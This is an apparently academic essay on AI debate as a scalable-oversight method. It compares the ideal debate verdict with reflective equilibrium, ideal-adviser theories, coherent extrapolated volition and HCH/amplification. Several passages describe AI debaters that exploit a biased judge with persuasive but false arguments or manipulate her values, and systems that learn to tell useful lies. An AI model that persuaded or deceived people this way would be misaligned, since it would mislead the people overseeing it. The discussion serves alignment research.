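Definitions that appeal to what would happen in other circumstances are also prone to the conditional fallacy, the mistake of overlooking that bringing about those circumstances may change the thing being defined. Shope (1978) named the fallacy in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* and found examples in theories of knowledge and in ethics.

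The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer has to turn on the light to see the chameleon's colour, and when the light comes on, the chameleon turns green. If its colour were whatever an observer would see in good light, it would already be green in the dark, but it is red.

A question about the judge can behave in the same way. Suppose the question is "Has this judge ever heard an argument about the rings of Saturn?" and she has not. In an ideal debate, the debater who says that she has can open with an argument about the rings of Saturn. By the time she decides, that debater is right and ought to win, so the ideal verdict is that she has heard such an argument. On the constitutive reading, that is the correct answer today, before anyone has mentioned Saturn to her, and it would be correct even if no debate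 ever took place.

Adding a date to the question solves this case, because a debate held this afternoon can't change whether she had heard such an argument by noon. But a date doesn't help with "Will this judge ever hear an argument about the rings of Saturn?" Suppose nobody ever holds the debate and she never hears such an argument. If the debate were held, she would hear one and would rightly answer yes. The definition therefore makes yes the correct answer, even though the answer is in fact no.

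Alvin Plantinga turned a related point into a general argument in 1982. His target, as stated in Brogaard and Salerno, in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, is the view that, necessarily, a statement is true if and only if an ideally rational person or community would believe it in ideal circumstances. Let Q be the statement that circumstances are ideal. In Wright's simplified version, the argument has these steps:

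1. Suppose there could be a situation in which Q was true but the people there did not believe it.
2. Since Q is true in that situation, the definition implies that people would believe Q if circumstances were ideal. Circumstances are ideal there, so the people do believe Q, which contradicts the supposition.
3. So, necessarily, if circumstances are ideal, people believe that they are.
4. It follows that people in the actual world would believe Q if circumstances were ideal.
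5. By the definition, that is all it takes for Q to be true. So circumstances are already ideal.

Nobody who defines truth by what would be accepted in ideal circumstances wants to conclude that those circumstances already exist, since they appeal to them because actual ones fall short. Plantinga concluded that the only sensible way to hold such a view of truth is to believe in God. The same problem arises when the judge's verdict after ideal debate defines the correct answer. If an ideal debate were taking place in front of the judge, she would answer yes to the question "Is an ideal debate taking place in front of this judge?" The definition therefore makes yes the correct answer now, while she is at home asleep. Philosophers have since examined whether arguments of this kind succeed. Girard and Moretti's *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, for example, approaches the question through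 the formal semantics of "if it were the case that" statements.

Wright's own remedy is to move the ideal conditions to the front of the sentence. Under the original definition, an answer is correct if and only if the judge would endorse it after an ideal debate. Under the revised principle, if an ideal debate took place, an answer would then be correct if and only if the judge endorsed it. In the case of the chameleon, if the light were on, the animal would be green if and only if the observer judged it green. This implies nothing about the animal's colour in the dark. Likewise, the revised principle implies nothing about what the judge has heard if nobody holds the debate. Wright thinks it still rules out what Putnam most wanted to rule out, that a theory could be ideal by every human standard and yet false.

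The remedy is awkward for debate because Irving and colleagues expect users of a trained system to take its answer without running the debate. When no debate is held, the revised principle does not imply that any answer is correct. Inferring the correct answer from the verdict of an imagined debate requires the further premise that holding the debate would not have changed the correct answer. This is obviously true of the number of primes, but often false of questions about what the judge believes, has heard or will do. Using the premise also means assuming that the question has a correct answer without a debate, which is the evidential reading.

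A puzzle published by the logician Frederic Fitch in 1963 leads to a similar difficulty. Suppose that a jar contains an even number of beans and that nobody will ever count them or form a rational belief about the number. Then it is true that the number is even and that nobody will ever rationally believe that it is. No judge could rationally endorse this truth, because by accepting the first half she would make the second half false. Anyone could count the beans, so the obstacle isn't missing evidence, as it was with the coin. Wright treats the puzzle as a special case of the conditional fallacy, and his revised principle handles it, because if a judge considered the statement in good conditions, it would be false and she would reject it. The puzzle adds little for debate beyond showing that some truths are out of reach of any verdict for purely logical reasons, and users are unlikely to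 ask about such truths.

### A training target need not define truth

The best defence of debate against all these examples is to stop defining the correct answer as the judge's verdict after ideal debate. A school can train chemists by rewarding high exam marks without believing that knowing chemistry is the same as getting high marks. This works as long as students who know more chemistry get higher marks. Similarly, the ideal verdict can be a good training target if it matches the truth on the questions people actually ask the system. Debate is then the wrong tool for questions about unrecorded coins or whether the judge will ever hear of Saturn.

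This defence concedes that winning is not what makes a factual answer correct. The constitutive reading then applies only to questions about the judge's own responses, such as which of two jokes she would find funnier, and perhaps to some questions of value. For all other questions, the definition no longer guarantees that the verdict matches the truth, so someone has to show that it does, and under what conditions. Training can't supply this evidence, because on either reading it rewards debaters according to the judge's verdict, even if its designers are sure the constitutive reading is wrong.

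The verdict also has to match the truth on the answers that debaters find when they search for whatever wins, not just on most of the answers that people would think of. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* (Tyre, 2022) compares debate to an efficient market in which buyers expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they will get. Competition still drives the price down to the cost of production, but the market produces more lollipops than the buyers would want if they knew themselves better. Similarly, debaters competing before a biased judge become as persuasive as possible to that judge. Tyre concludes that sufficiently skilled debaters will exploit any difference between what is true and what is persuasive.

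On the constitutive reading, whatever the best debaters could persuade the judge of would be correct, so a biased judge would be as good as any other. Irving and Askell disagree, warning in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that if the judge is biased, a debater who plays optimally might win "with convincing but wrong arguments".

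## Value questions: reflective equilibrium, ideal advisers and extrapolated volition

Ruth, an accountant, wonders whether to leave her firm and work for a charity that finds homes for refugees. She asks a system trained by debate what she should do. The answer depends at least partly on what she cares about, and no single hidden fact, such as how a coin landed, settles it. The verdict she would reach after hearing the best arguments on both sides is therefore more plausible as the correct answer here than it was when the question was how many primes are below 16.

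Someone else with the same offer and the same information could rightly decide differently because they care less about money. It would also be odd to tell Ruth that she should leave if nothing anyone could show or tell her would convince her. In both respects, her question is more like whether a joke is funny than like a question of fact.

Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes, would still reject the constitutive reading. Suppose a judge hears an ideal debate and sees nothing wrong with an employer keeping part of the cleaners' wages. On the constitutive reading, the employer does nothing wrong, at least by that judge's standard. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to treat the verdict as evidence of the correct answer, even on questions of value.

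Value questions also contain factual ones. Ruth's decision depends on whether the charity can pay her next year, and her verdict doesn't change whether it can. Irving and Askell write in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that nobody building a model of what people want can cleanly separate values from facts. So the constitutive reading covers, at most, how much each fact should count once the facts are known.

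Ruth's opinion today can't be the standard for that either, because she may be tired, misinformed or inconsistent. Philosophers who tie value to people's attitudes therefore usually appeal to the attitudes people would have in better conditions. They disagree about what those conditions are.

### Coherence among a person's own judgments

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman described how people justify rules of inference in logic. They test a rule by asking whether it permits the inferences they accept, and they test an inference by asking whether it follows the rules they accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, they give up whichever they are less attached to. John Rawls applied this procedure to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the state in which a person's principles and judgments agree reflective equilibrium. He counted only considered judgments,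 which excludes those people make when they are upset, hesitant or likely to gain from the answer.

In 1979, Norman Daniels distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. The narrow version only fits principles to judgments. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) explains that the wide version adds background theories, such as theories of what a person is or how societies work. These theories need support from outside the moral judgments they test, because otherwise the whole set could be just the person's prejudices made consistent. In wide reflective equilibrium, the judgments, principles and theories all support one another. The person may revise any of them to get there, and none has priority.

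Goodman, Rawls and Daniels used reflective equilibrium to describe how people justify what they believe. Using it to define the correct answer requires the further claim that an answer is correct because the person would accept it in equilibrium. Here too, there is a choice between this constitutive reading and an evidential one, which treats the person's acceptance only as evidence that the answer is correct.

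### Advisers who know everything

Another approach replaces the person with someone better placed to judge. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth analysed moral statements as statements about how any ideal observer would react. Ideal observers know every non-moral fact and can picture all of them vividly at once. They have no special attachment to anyone, no passions that could sway them and no inconsistent reactions. Otherwise they are normal human beings. Because the analysis refers to *any* ideal observer, it gives no verdict on an act if two such observers would react to it differently.

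Firth's observer is no one in particular, so it suits the question "Is this right?" better than "What should I do with my life?" Full-information accounts instead use an improved version of the person asking.

Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests desires. A desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly thinks about all the relevant information available at the time. Brandt ruled out influence by other people through prestige, evaluative language, or rewards and punishments. A debater who told Ruth that staying would be cowardly would break his rules.

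Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, and Railton takes this to show what is good for Lonnie. Railton asks what the informed person would want their uninformed self to want, rather than what they would want for themselves, and this avoids a form of the conditional fallacy. For example, a fully informed Ruth has no reason to read the charity's accounts, because she already knows what is in them, but the actual Ruth does have a reason.

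In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith required coherent desires as well as information. On his account, a person has reason to do in a situation what they would want themselves to do there if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates well, which includes working their desires into a unified and coherent set. Smith also thought that talk of reasons presupposes that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any situation.

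### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a target of this kind for a very powerful AI system, with the whole of humanity in place of a single person. He introduces it with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they

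- knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is;
- thought faster, which also covers thinking better;
- were more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition leaves out the killing;
- had grown up further together, so that the extrapolation includes how people influence one another.

The system acts on people's extrapolated wishes only where those wishes converge and agree. The extrapolation also depends on people's own wishes about which of their desires should count.

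Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread means the result is unpredictable. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a result at a short distance, need long education and argument before agreeing with one at a medium distance, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

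Paul Christiano, later one of the inventors of debate, tried to make such a target mathematically precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012). "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a procedure that determines it. *Indirect decision theory* contains a simple version, in which the value of a possible world is how good the author would judge it to be after idealized reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes Christiano's construction as starting with a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which that brain reflects for centuries on what is good. The goal is whatever utility function, or scoring of possible worlds, the brain then produces. Like "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", this goal is easy to write down but very hard to compute, so an AI system would have to estimate it without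 running the centuries of thought. Christiano called it the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### Better judges or better arguments

| Definition | Whose judgment | What is improved | Who supplies the arguments | Is there an opponent? | Can anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
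| Wide reflective equilibrium | The person's own | Consistency of judgments, principles and theories | The person, with help from the sciences | No | Yes, but nobody finishes |
| Ideal observer | An imaginary impartial person's | Knowledge, imagination, impartiality | Nobody; the observer already has the facts | No | No |
| Full-information adviser | An improved version of the person | Knowledge, reasoning, sometimes coherence | Nobody; the adviser already has the facts | No | No |
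| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone's, combined | Knowledge, thinking, character, shared growth | The imagined people, as they develop together | Not by design | No; an AI system must predict it |
| Indirect normativity | One modelled person's | Time to reflect | The modelled person | No | No; an AI system must estimate it |
| Debate | An actual judge's | The arguments the judge hears | Two AI systems | Yes | Yes, with imperfect debaters |

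Debate improves the arguments the judge hears, while the other definitions improve the judge. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since a good argument also teaches the judge something. But a debater has to work with Ruth's actual memory, patience and temper, whereas Railton can suppose that she has better ones. Irving and Askell contrast the question "Do you prefer A or B?" with "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" Debate chooses S through a contest between two sides that each want a different S to prevail.

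Debate therefore never reaches a long distance in Yudkowsky's sense, since even a wise conclusion can't win if the judge finds it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky recommends something close to this between friends. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too keen to interfere in their lives.

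Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a powerful AI system. Suppose a genie explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous, Fred angrily tells it to stop talking and obey, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. Debate has the same structure, because the judge hears the best warning available and their decision then stands. If Fred is the judge and ignores the warning, the ideal verdict favours the dangerous wish, and on the constitutive reading it is correct to grant it.

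### Ruth's decision under three definitions

Suppose Ruth pays the rent on her father's flat out of her salary, and thinks it would be wrong to let him lose the flat. She also believes that people should do whatever work helps others most. She admires a friend who left a bank to become a teacher, but doesn't think the friend was obliged to. In the autumn, her father will decide to move in with his sister. He hasn't thought of this yet, and nobody has any evidence that he will.

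Ruth seeks wide reflective equilibrium and notices that her principle conflicts with two of her judgments. It implies that her friend was obliged to leave the bank, and it gives her father's rent no special weight. She reads some psychology about how people find noble reasons for staying comfortable, and begins to doubt her judgment about the rent. But she would say the same about a stranger in her position, so she keeps that judgment and changes the principle. Her new principle is that people should help others as much as they can while keeping the commitments they have already made, so she stays at the firm and gives money to the charity.

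Railton's fully informed Ruth knows what will happen in the autumn and that the actual Ruth would enjoy the new work, so she wants the actual Ruth to leave. Brandt's account could give a different answer, because it counts only available information, and the information that Ruth's father will change his mind isn't available to anyone.

In the debate, one system answers that Ruth should ask her firm for a year's unpaid leave, which had not occurred to her. The other says that she should stay, and points out that the firm refused a colleague's request last year. The first replies that the colleague had worked there for only six months, while Ruth has worked there for nine years, and that her savings would cover her father's rent for the year. This convinces Ruth, so the first system's answer wins.

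The three definitions give three different answers mostly because they draw on different information. If everyone knew that the father was about to move, the revised principle would no longer count against leaving, a debater would mention the move at once, and all three definitions might agree. They would still differ in other ways even if the facts were the same. Reflective equilibrium requires Ruth to make her principle and her judgments fit together. A debater points out an inconsistency only if doing so helps them win, so Ruth's principle and judgments may still conflict after an ideal debate. A fully informed Ruth who vividly imagines every refugee family might give their needs far more weight than the actual Ruth ever would.

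### Can anyone appreciate every life at once?

Full information is hard to define. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman objected that people can represent the same facts in different ways, and that the representation affects what they want. Ruth may react one way to a table of refugee numbers and another way to a photograph of a family in a bus shelter. Both are accurate, and requiring the information to be vivid doesn't determine which one she should have in mind when she decides.

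This objection applies to debate with some force, because the debaters present the facts in whatever way wins. Debate does at least have a procedure for choosing between presentations. If one side shows the photograph, the other can answer with the table, or with a photograph of Ruth's father. The presentation that most persuades Ruth after the strongest reply wins. That gives a definite result, but it doesn't show that Ruth has given each fact its proper weight.

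David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no adviser could know what all of a person's possible lives would be like. A description is often not enough, so the adviser would have to experience the lives. If the adviser experiences them one after another, the earlier lives change how the later ones feel. Somebody who remembers a career in banking can't find out what it is like to grow up in a village where nobody has heard of banks. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but there is little reason to trust anyone's preferences after such a shock.

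Nobody in a debate has to do this, so Sobel's argument doesn't count against the coherence of the ideal verdict. But debate avoids the problem by requiring less. Ruth has never worked for a charity, and she decides based on what two systems tell her about it. On the constitutive reading, her verdict is correct even if a week in the new job would have changed her mind. A debater can reduce this problem by answering "Volunteer for a month first," if that answer wins.

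Connie Rosati questions the ideal adviser's authority in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To appreciate all her possible lives, Ruth would need sympathies and habits of mind that she doesn't have, and gaining them might change her character so much that the actual Ruth has no particular reason to listen to the person she would become. Railton's defenders can reply that the adviser is concerned with what the actual Ruth should want, and that people often take advice from someone who knows more but is not much like them. For a single decision, the adviser may need only the information that bears on it, which would change her less.

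Debate largely avoids Rosati's objection, because the person who reaches the verdict is Ruth herself after an hour of debate. This is probably the best reason to prefer the ideal verdict to its rivals as a definition of the correct answer to personal questions. The advantage shrinks as the debate gets longer. If settling the question took ten years, Ruth might also have become a very different person from the one who asked it.

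Some philosophers raise a more basic question about all these theories. If a person's attitudes create value, why should anyone improve those attitudes before consulting them, and why should Ruth's verdict after a debate count for more than her opinion beforehand? People check a thermometer's accuracy because the room's temperature doesn't depend on the reading, but value created by attitudes does depend on them. One answer is that Ruth doesn't want to decide based on a mistake, so correcting her beliefs serves something she already cares about. This justifies telling her that the firm might grant her leave, but it gives less support to making her more consistent or impartial than she wants to be.

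### Reflection that ends in different places

Suppose two copies of Ruth have unlimited time and eventually read the same books and have the same experiences, but in a different order. One starts with a month in a refugee camp and the other with a month nursing her father. The first reads everything afterwards with the camp in mind, and concludes that the needs of strangers come first. The second concludes that nobody's claims are as strong as those of the people who brought her up. Both end up fully informed and consistent, and each is glad that she began where she did.

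If this can happen, "what Ruth would want after full reflection" has no single meaning. Asking the two copies whether they reflected well doesn't help, because each approves of the process that formed her. Asking the actual Ruth which order she prefers doesn't help much either, because she may have no preference, and she could reasonably change her mind once she saw where the order led.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point in an essay on teaching AI systems to do what he calls human-like philosophy. He asks whether people may use pigs in medical experiments, and doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to this case. Even people who start with the same values could refine them differently. They may still care a great deal about extending the practice in their own way, although they couldn't say exactly what that way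 is.

Critics of reflective equilibrium have long raised the same problem, that a person could reach several equally coherent sets of beliefs. Brophy reports the reply that one can compare these sets as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain, how well they fit the evidence and how simple they are. This analogy is of limited help, because scientists value simplicity partly on the grounds that simple theories have often made accurate predictions, while the two Ruths might disagree about whether moral principles ought to be simple.

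A fuller reply is that many paths may still agree about most things. Probably none of them ends with Ruth gambling away her father's rent, so the definition can rule that out even if it doesn't settle the choice between the firm and the charity. Carlsmith adds that less may depend on getting a case right when it is so unusual that a concept doesn't clearly apply to it. That doesn't help with Ruth's choice, because hers isn't such a case.

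A debate protocol fixes the path of reflection, so the ideal verdict is definite in a way that "full reflection" is not. But someone still has to choose the protocol, and the verdict can depend on that choice. Suppose someone applies Kovařík and Carey's test of swapping the speaking order, and Ruth says "leave" with one order and "stay" with the other. On the evidential reading, at least one verdict is wrong. On the constitutive reading, each is correct for its own protocol, which doesn't help Ruth unless she has a reason to prefer one protocol. It may be more accurate to say that her values don't yet settle the question and that she has to make up her mind.

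Path dependence also makes manipulation hard to define. If a salesman talks Ruth into believing that 15 is prime, anyone can see that she is wrong. But if a debater talks her into caring less about her father, then on the constitutive reading no independent fact shows whether she has gained an insight or been tricked. The opponent can accuse the debater of manipulating her, but Ruth then has to judge that accusation too. Carlsmith treats manipulation as one of the concepts on which a great deal depends, because advanced AI systems will have to apply it in situations people can't understand, and in ways those people would endorse.

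### Whose verdict counts

Ruth is the natural judge of her own career, but the decision also affects her father. After the same ideal debate, she might say "leave" and he might say "stay". On the constitutive reading, each answer is correct relative to one judge, but the system still has to give a single answer. Irving and Askell mostly discuss aligning a system with one person because they think that problem is hard enough, not because they think groups are unimportant.

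For some questions, a community has to be the judge. Irving and Askell mention the trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. In one community, the correct choice might be to return at least half, while another community might have a different answer. An outsider could learn a community's answer by asking earlier players how much one *should* return, but not by asking how much most people do return.

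Firth's definition requires agreement among all ideal observers, and Smith's requires it among all fully rational people. Yudkowsky counts agreement by degrees. If 60% of humanity has a slight and muddled preference for something, a strong and clear preference of 10% against it might outweigh them. His system also needs less agreement to prevent a narrow range of outcomes than to bring one about. He gives the example of distant future selves who would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody today could follow. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to predict, the system leaves the question open and calls a programmer, or shuts down.

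Irving and Askell expect that people will sometimes still disagree after reflection. In those cases, they consider a system aligned if it recognises the disagreement and then either does something that is reasonable whichever side is right or returns the question to people for further deliberation. This isn't always possible. A driver whose brakes fail, for example, must swerve left or right at once, however uncertain they are. But Irving and Askell believe that, for long-term safety, doing nothing is usually available as a safe fallback. They grant that it may not be the best option, but argue that the result at least resembles a world without any powerful AI system.

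Doing nothing is safest when the danger comes from the AI system's own actions, but it is not neutral between the people who disagree. If Ruth puts off her decision, she stays at the firm, as her father wanted. If a hospital committee can't agree on a new rule for allocating kidneys and waits, the old rule still determines which patients live.

A debate before one judge also doesn't show whether other people would disagree. A judge may have a 90% chance of choosing an answer that half the population would reject after hearing the same arguments. Repeating the debate before different judges could reveal this. Alternatively, a debater could answer "People disagree about this, so wait" and argue that this is the most useful true answer. Whether it wins depends on how willing the judge is to take the other side seriously.

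Some recent critics think idealized agreement is the wrong goal. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that disagreements are really misunderstandings and that everyone's better self would endorse the same underlying objective. They cite Yudkowsky's proposal in connection with this idea. In their view, societies work because they have shared ways of settling conflicts, even though no argument could remove their disagreements. Trying to align everyone may mean that one group imposes its values on the others.

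This describes Yudkowsky a little unfairly, because his system acts only on the wishes that agree and stops if there are too few. The criticism has less force against Irving and Askell, who expect disagreement to last. But it counts against treating one judge's ideal verdict as the correct answer for everybody. If the verdict is to bind people who disagree with it, they need a fair way to choose the judge, and debate doesn't provide one.

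*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies four theses that underlie much work on alignment. One is that a system serving several people should satisfy their aggregated preferences as far as possible. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject this target because they think even coherent and widely accepted preferences often damage societies. They would train systems to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would let people's differing values determine only what those limits leave open. Kazeev and Phan argue that people say they want accurate answers but reward agreement over correction, especially when the correction threatens how they see themselves. A debater who tells Ruth that she mainly wants to impress her friends may therefore lose, even if the claim is true.

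They also see a danger in the opposite approach, judging a system only by its outcomes. Such a system would learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. A fully informed adviser might recommend the same lie. They therefore make honesty a limit that no good outcome can override. But they defend their limits as what people aspire to when reflecting on the AI they would want. This defense also appeals to improved judgment, though about the rules for a system rather than particular answers.

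Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to help people flourish without imposing an ideal of the good life. They distinguish guidance a person has agreed to from goals someone else has set for that person, and want individuals and communities to keep the power to choose. A debate with Ruth as the judge fits these aims well. The system that Irving and colleagues describe may not, because they expect a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates. If that model learned from other people's verdicts, Ruth would get the answer those people would find convincing in her place.

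## Answers computed from many small human judgments

Ruth can't reflect for a thousand years, but many people could each spend a day on one part of her question. Paul Christiano based a definition on this idea, in which those people are all copies of the person who asked. Each copy may pass parts of its question to further copies, which may do the same. He called the arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

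### A house purchase in seven small answers

With a limit on depth, the definition takes two lines. H is a person, whom Christiano calls Hugh:

- HCH₀(q) is Hugh's answer to question q after a day's work on his own.
- HCHₙ(q) is Hugh's answer to q after a day in which he may put subquestions to HCHₙ₋₁.

Suppose Hugh wants to know whether to pay £300,000 for a house, and the limit is two. He asks what the repairs would cost and what the house would be worth afterwards. One copy of Hugh receives the question about repairs and asks two further copies about the roof and the wiring. They have nobody to ask, so they read the builders' quotations and reply £12,000 and £6,000, and the first copy reports £18,000. Another copy receives the question about value. It asks what two similar houses nearby sold for, hears £330,000 and £326,000, and reports £328,000. Hugh adds the repairs to the price, sees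 that £318,000 is less than £328,000, and answers yes.

Nothing in this tree defines a good purchase. Hugh's standard appears only in how he splits the question and combines the replies, and if he dreaded building work, he might have answered no from the same figures. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) likewise say that their training method has no external measure of a good answer, and that the way a person combines subanswers usually involves both facts and value judgments.

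Christiano's own definition, in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016), has no depth limit. He imagines a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. He thought this was the best available way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though it had plenty of problems. He hoped that practical systems built on this pattern would be as capable as the learning algorithms inside them and would stay faithful to that enlightened judgment, at least if the human was prudent and wise. But he didn't know whether to expect either, and he saw a tension between them, because a more guarded Hugh makes the system safer but less capable. He suggests using HCH's own evaluation to test faithfulness, so the definition also serves as the standard for judging its approximations.

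A commenter asked what a tree of ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten subquestions. Christiano guessed that the people in it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if they could also pass on references to longer texts. The tree contains about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years, but one day is too short for any person in it to become fluent in calculus. Christiano acknowledged that most people were less optimistic. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he asks whether some kinds of reasoning work even though no team of humans could understand them.

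Without a depth limit, the definition may not pick out a single answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, any answer fits, because each copy repeats what the next one says. Worse, the same commenter suggested, an answer could brainwash whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that there can be several solutions when the chain of questions has no end, and that someone would then have to rule out the bad ones. A depth limit solves this, since the people at the bottom have nobody to ask. But the answer then depends on the limit, much as an ideal verdict depends on the length of the debate.

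### Training a system towards HCH

Amplification is a training method that aims at the same answers as a billion copies of Hugh, but uses only one Hugh and one AI system, X. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes its simplest form: a human answers questions with access to a model, the model learns to imitate those answers, and the process repeats.

In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, Hugh receives a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions, and writes an answer. A second model learns to predict the subquestions and final answers Hugh would write, so that he doesn't have to produce every training example himself. X then learns to give in one step the answer that Hugh, or the model of him, gives with X's help. At first X's replies are useless, so X can learn only the answers Hugh gives without help. Once X has learned those, Hugh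 can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. If X learned perfectly, it would answer every question as Hugh would if he could consult X, which is the condition that defines HCH.

Christiano and colleagues ran this process on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. X learned them nearly as fast as a system trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas the other system needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program took Hugh's place, so the experiment doesn't show that a person can break up the questions people care about. It also doesn't show that X follows the steps in the tree, because training discards the tree and X may reach its answers in an entirely different way.

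### One comparison or ten rounds of them

Irving and colleagues discovered debate while trying to understand amplification better. They expect the two methods to have similar capabilities in theory, because a game with polynomially many moves and a recursion of polynomial depth both correspond to PSPACE, the class in the debate theorem. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that HCH reaches PSPACE, meaning that for each problem in the class, Hugh could follow a strategy that would make a perfectly trained model answer correctly. In the proof, Hugh carries out one step of a computer program and asks a copy to continue from there, which makes him as artificial as the judge in the debate theorem. A follow-up post raised the result to EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, but only for HCH without a polynomial depth limit.

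One commenter on the post doubted that such classes describe people well. He wrote that he could solve small instances of a problem that is hard for computers in general, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is easy by the theory's standards.

The two methods differ in the depth they need. Suppose there are 1,024 possible vacation destinations and Hugh can compare only two at a time. In HCH, he splits the list in half, asks a copy of himself for the best destination in each half, and compares the two replies. The copies do the same with their halves, so the tree needs ten levels and 1,023 comparisons. For N destinations, the depth is about log₂ N. A debate needs only two statements and one comparison. Irving and colleagues conclude that shallow debate is more powerful than shallow amplification. This advantage depends on the debaters already knowing the best destination.

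HCH can also give an answer where the ideal verdict gives none. With the three flats that each lose to one of the others, no answer survives debate. Hugh can still set one flat aside, ask which of the other two is better, and compare the winner with the first flat. The flat he set aside always wins, so the answer depends entirely on which one he chose to set aside.

### The question nobody asks

Now suppose the council has approved a lorry depot behind the house Hugh wants to buy, which will reduce the house's value by £40,000. The decision is in a public register, but Hugh has never bought a house and doesn't think to check it. Neither do his copies, because they have the same experience. The tree still returns £328,000, and HCH answers yes.

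In a debate, one side shows Hugh the entry in the register. He understands at once what a depot would mean, and the other side has no good reply, so the ideal verdict is no. Hugh only had to recognise the importance of a fact that a debater had found, without thinking of the question himself. Irving and colleagues see this as an apparent advantage of debate, which can work even when no human could find the right subquestions.

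More copies don't necessarily fix the problem. Hugh could ask one of them what else he should find out, but it may have no more ideas than he does. If he were very methodical, he could have copies read every public record about the street, and one would come across the depot. As another remedy, Irving and colleagues suggest training the part of the system that asks the subquestions so that it exposes inconsistencies in the answers. They say this removes debate's advantage, but it does so by making amplification more like debate.

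The two definitions can also disagree in the opposite way. Suppose there is no depot, but one debater shows Hugh a photograph of the street under two metres of water in 1953. The other replies that the town has since built a flood barrier and that flood insurance costs £40 a year. Hugh believes this but can't stop thinking about the photograph, so he decides against the house. In HCH, he asks a copy what the flood risk would cost him, and the copy reads the insurance quote and replies "£40 a year". He has no reason to be afraid, so he buys the house.

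According to Christiano and colleagues, the main conceptual difference is that in amplification an independent copy of the system answers each subquestion, whereas in debate the answers come from debaters defending a position on the main question. An independent copy has nothing to gain from sending Hugh the photograph. On an evidential reading, HCH is wrong about the depot and debate is wrong about the flood. On a constitutive reading, someone first has to say which definition "correct" refers to, because the two definitions give opposite answers for the same person with the same records.

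### Deciding one narrow claim

In the flood example, the photograph works because Hugh rules on the whole case at once. Researchers at OpenAI tried to prevent this by having the judge decide only a small part of the dispute. One of them, Beth Barnes, said on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that debate is an efficient way to create an overseer who knows everything the model knows. She compared its structure to the tree in HCH.

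*Writeup*, a 2020 progress report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes multi-round debates between people. In each round, both debaters support their position with a few short claims and object to the other's. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The winner of the last round wins the whole debate. In that round, the judge decides whether a narrow claim is "more accurate and helpful" with the objection or without it. If the debaters concede every objection before reaching the depth limit, the judge assumes that he or she would probably have accepted any of those objections after a debate. The deciding verdict can therefore depend on assumed verdicts in debates that never took place.

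This gave the judge a rule for deciding but didn't define the correct answer, for which Barnes and colleagues relied on physics. One of their questions was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.) One debater defended the correct answer and the other a worse one. The researchers aimed for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. They wanted questions where "there is clearly one right answer" for anyone who understood them. They had trouble with several that had seemed promising, because while preparing the dishonest side they found a reasonable case for a different answer.

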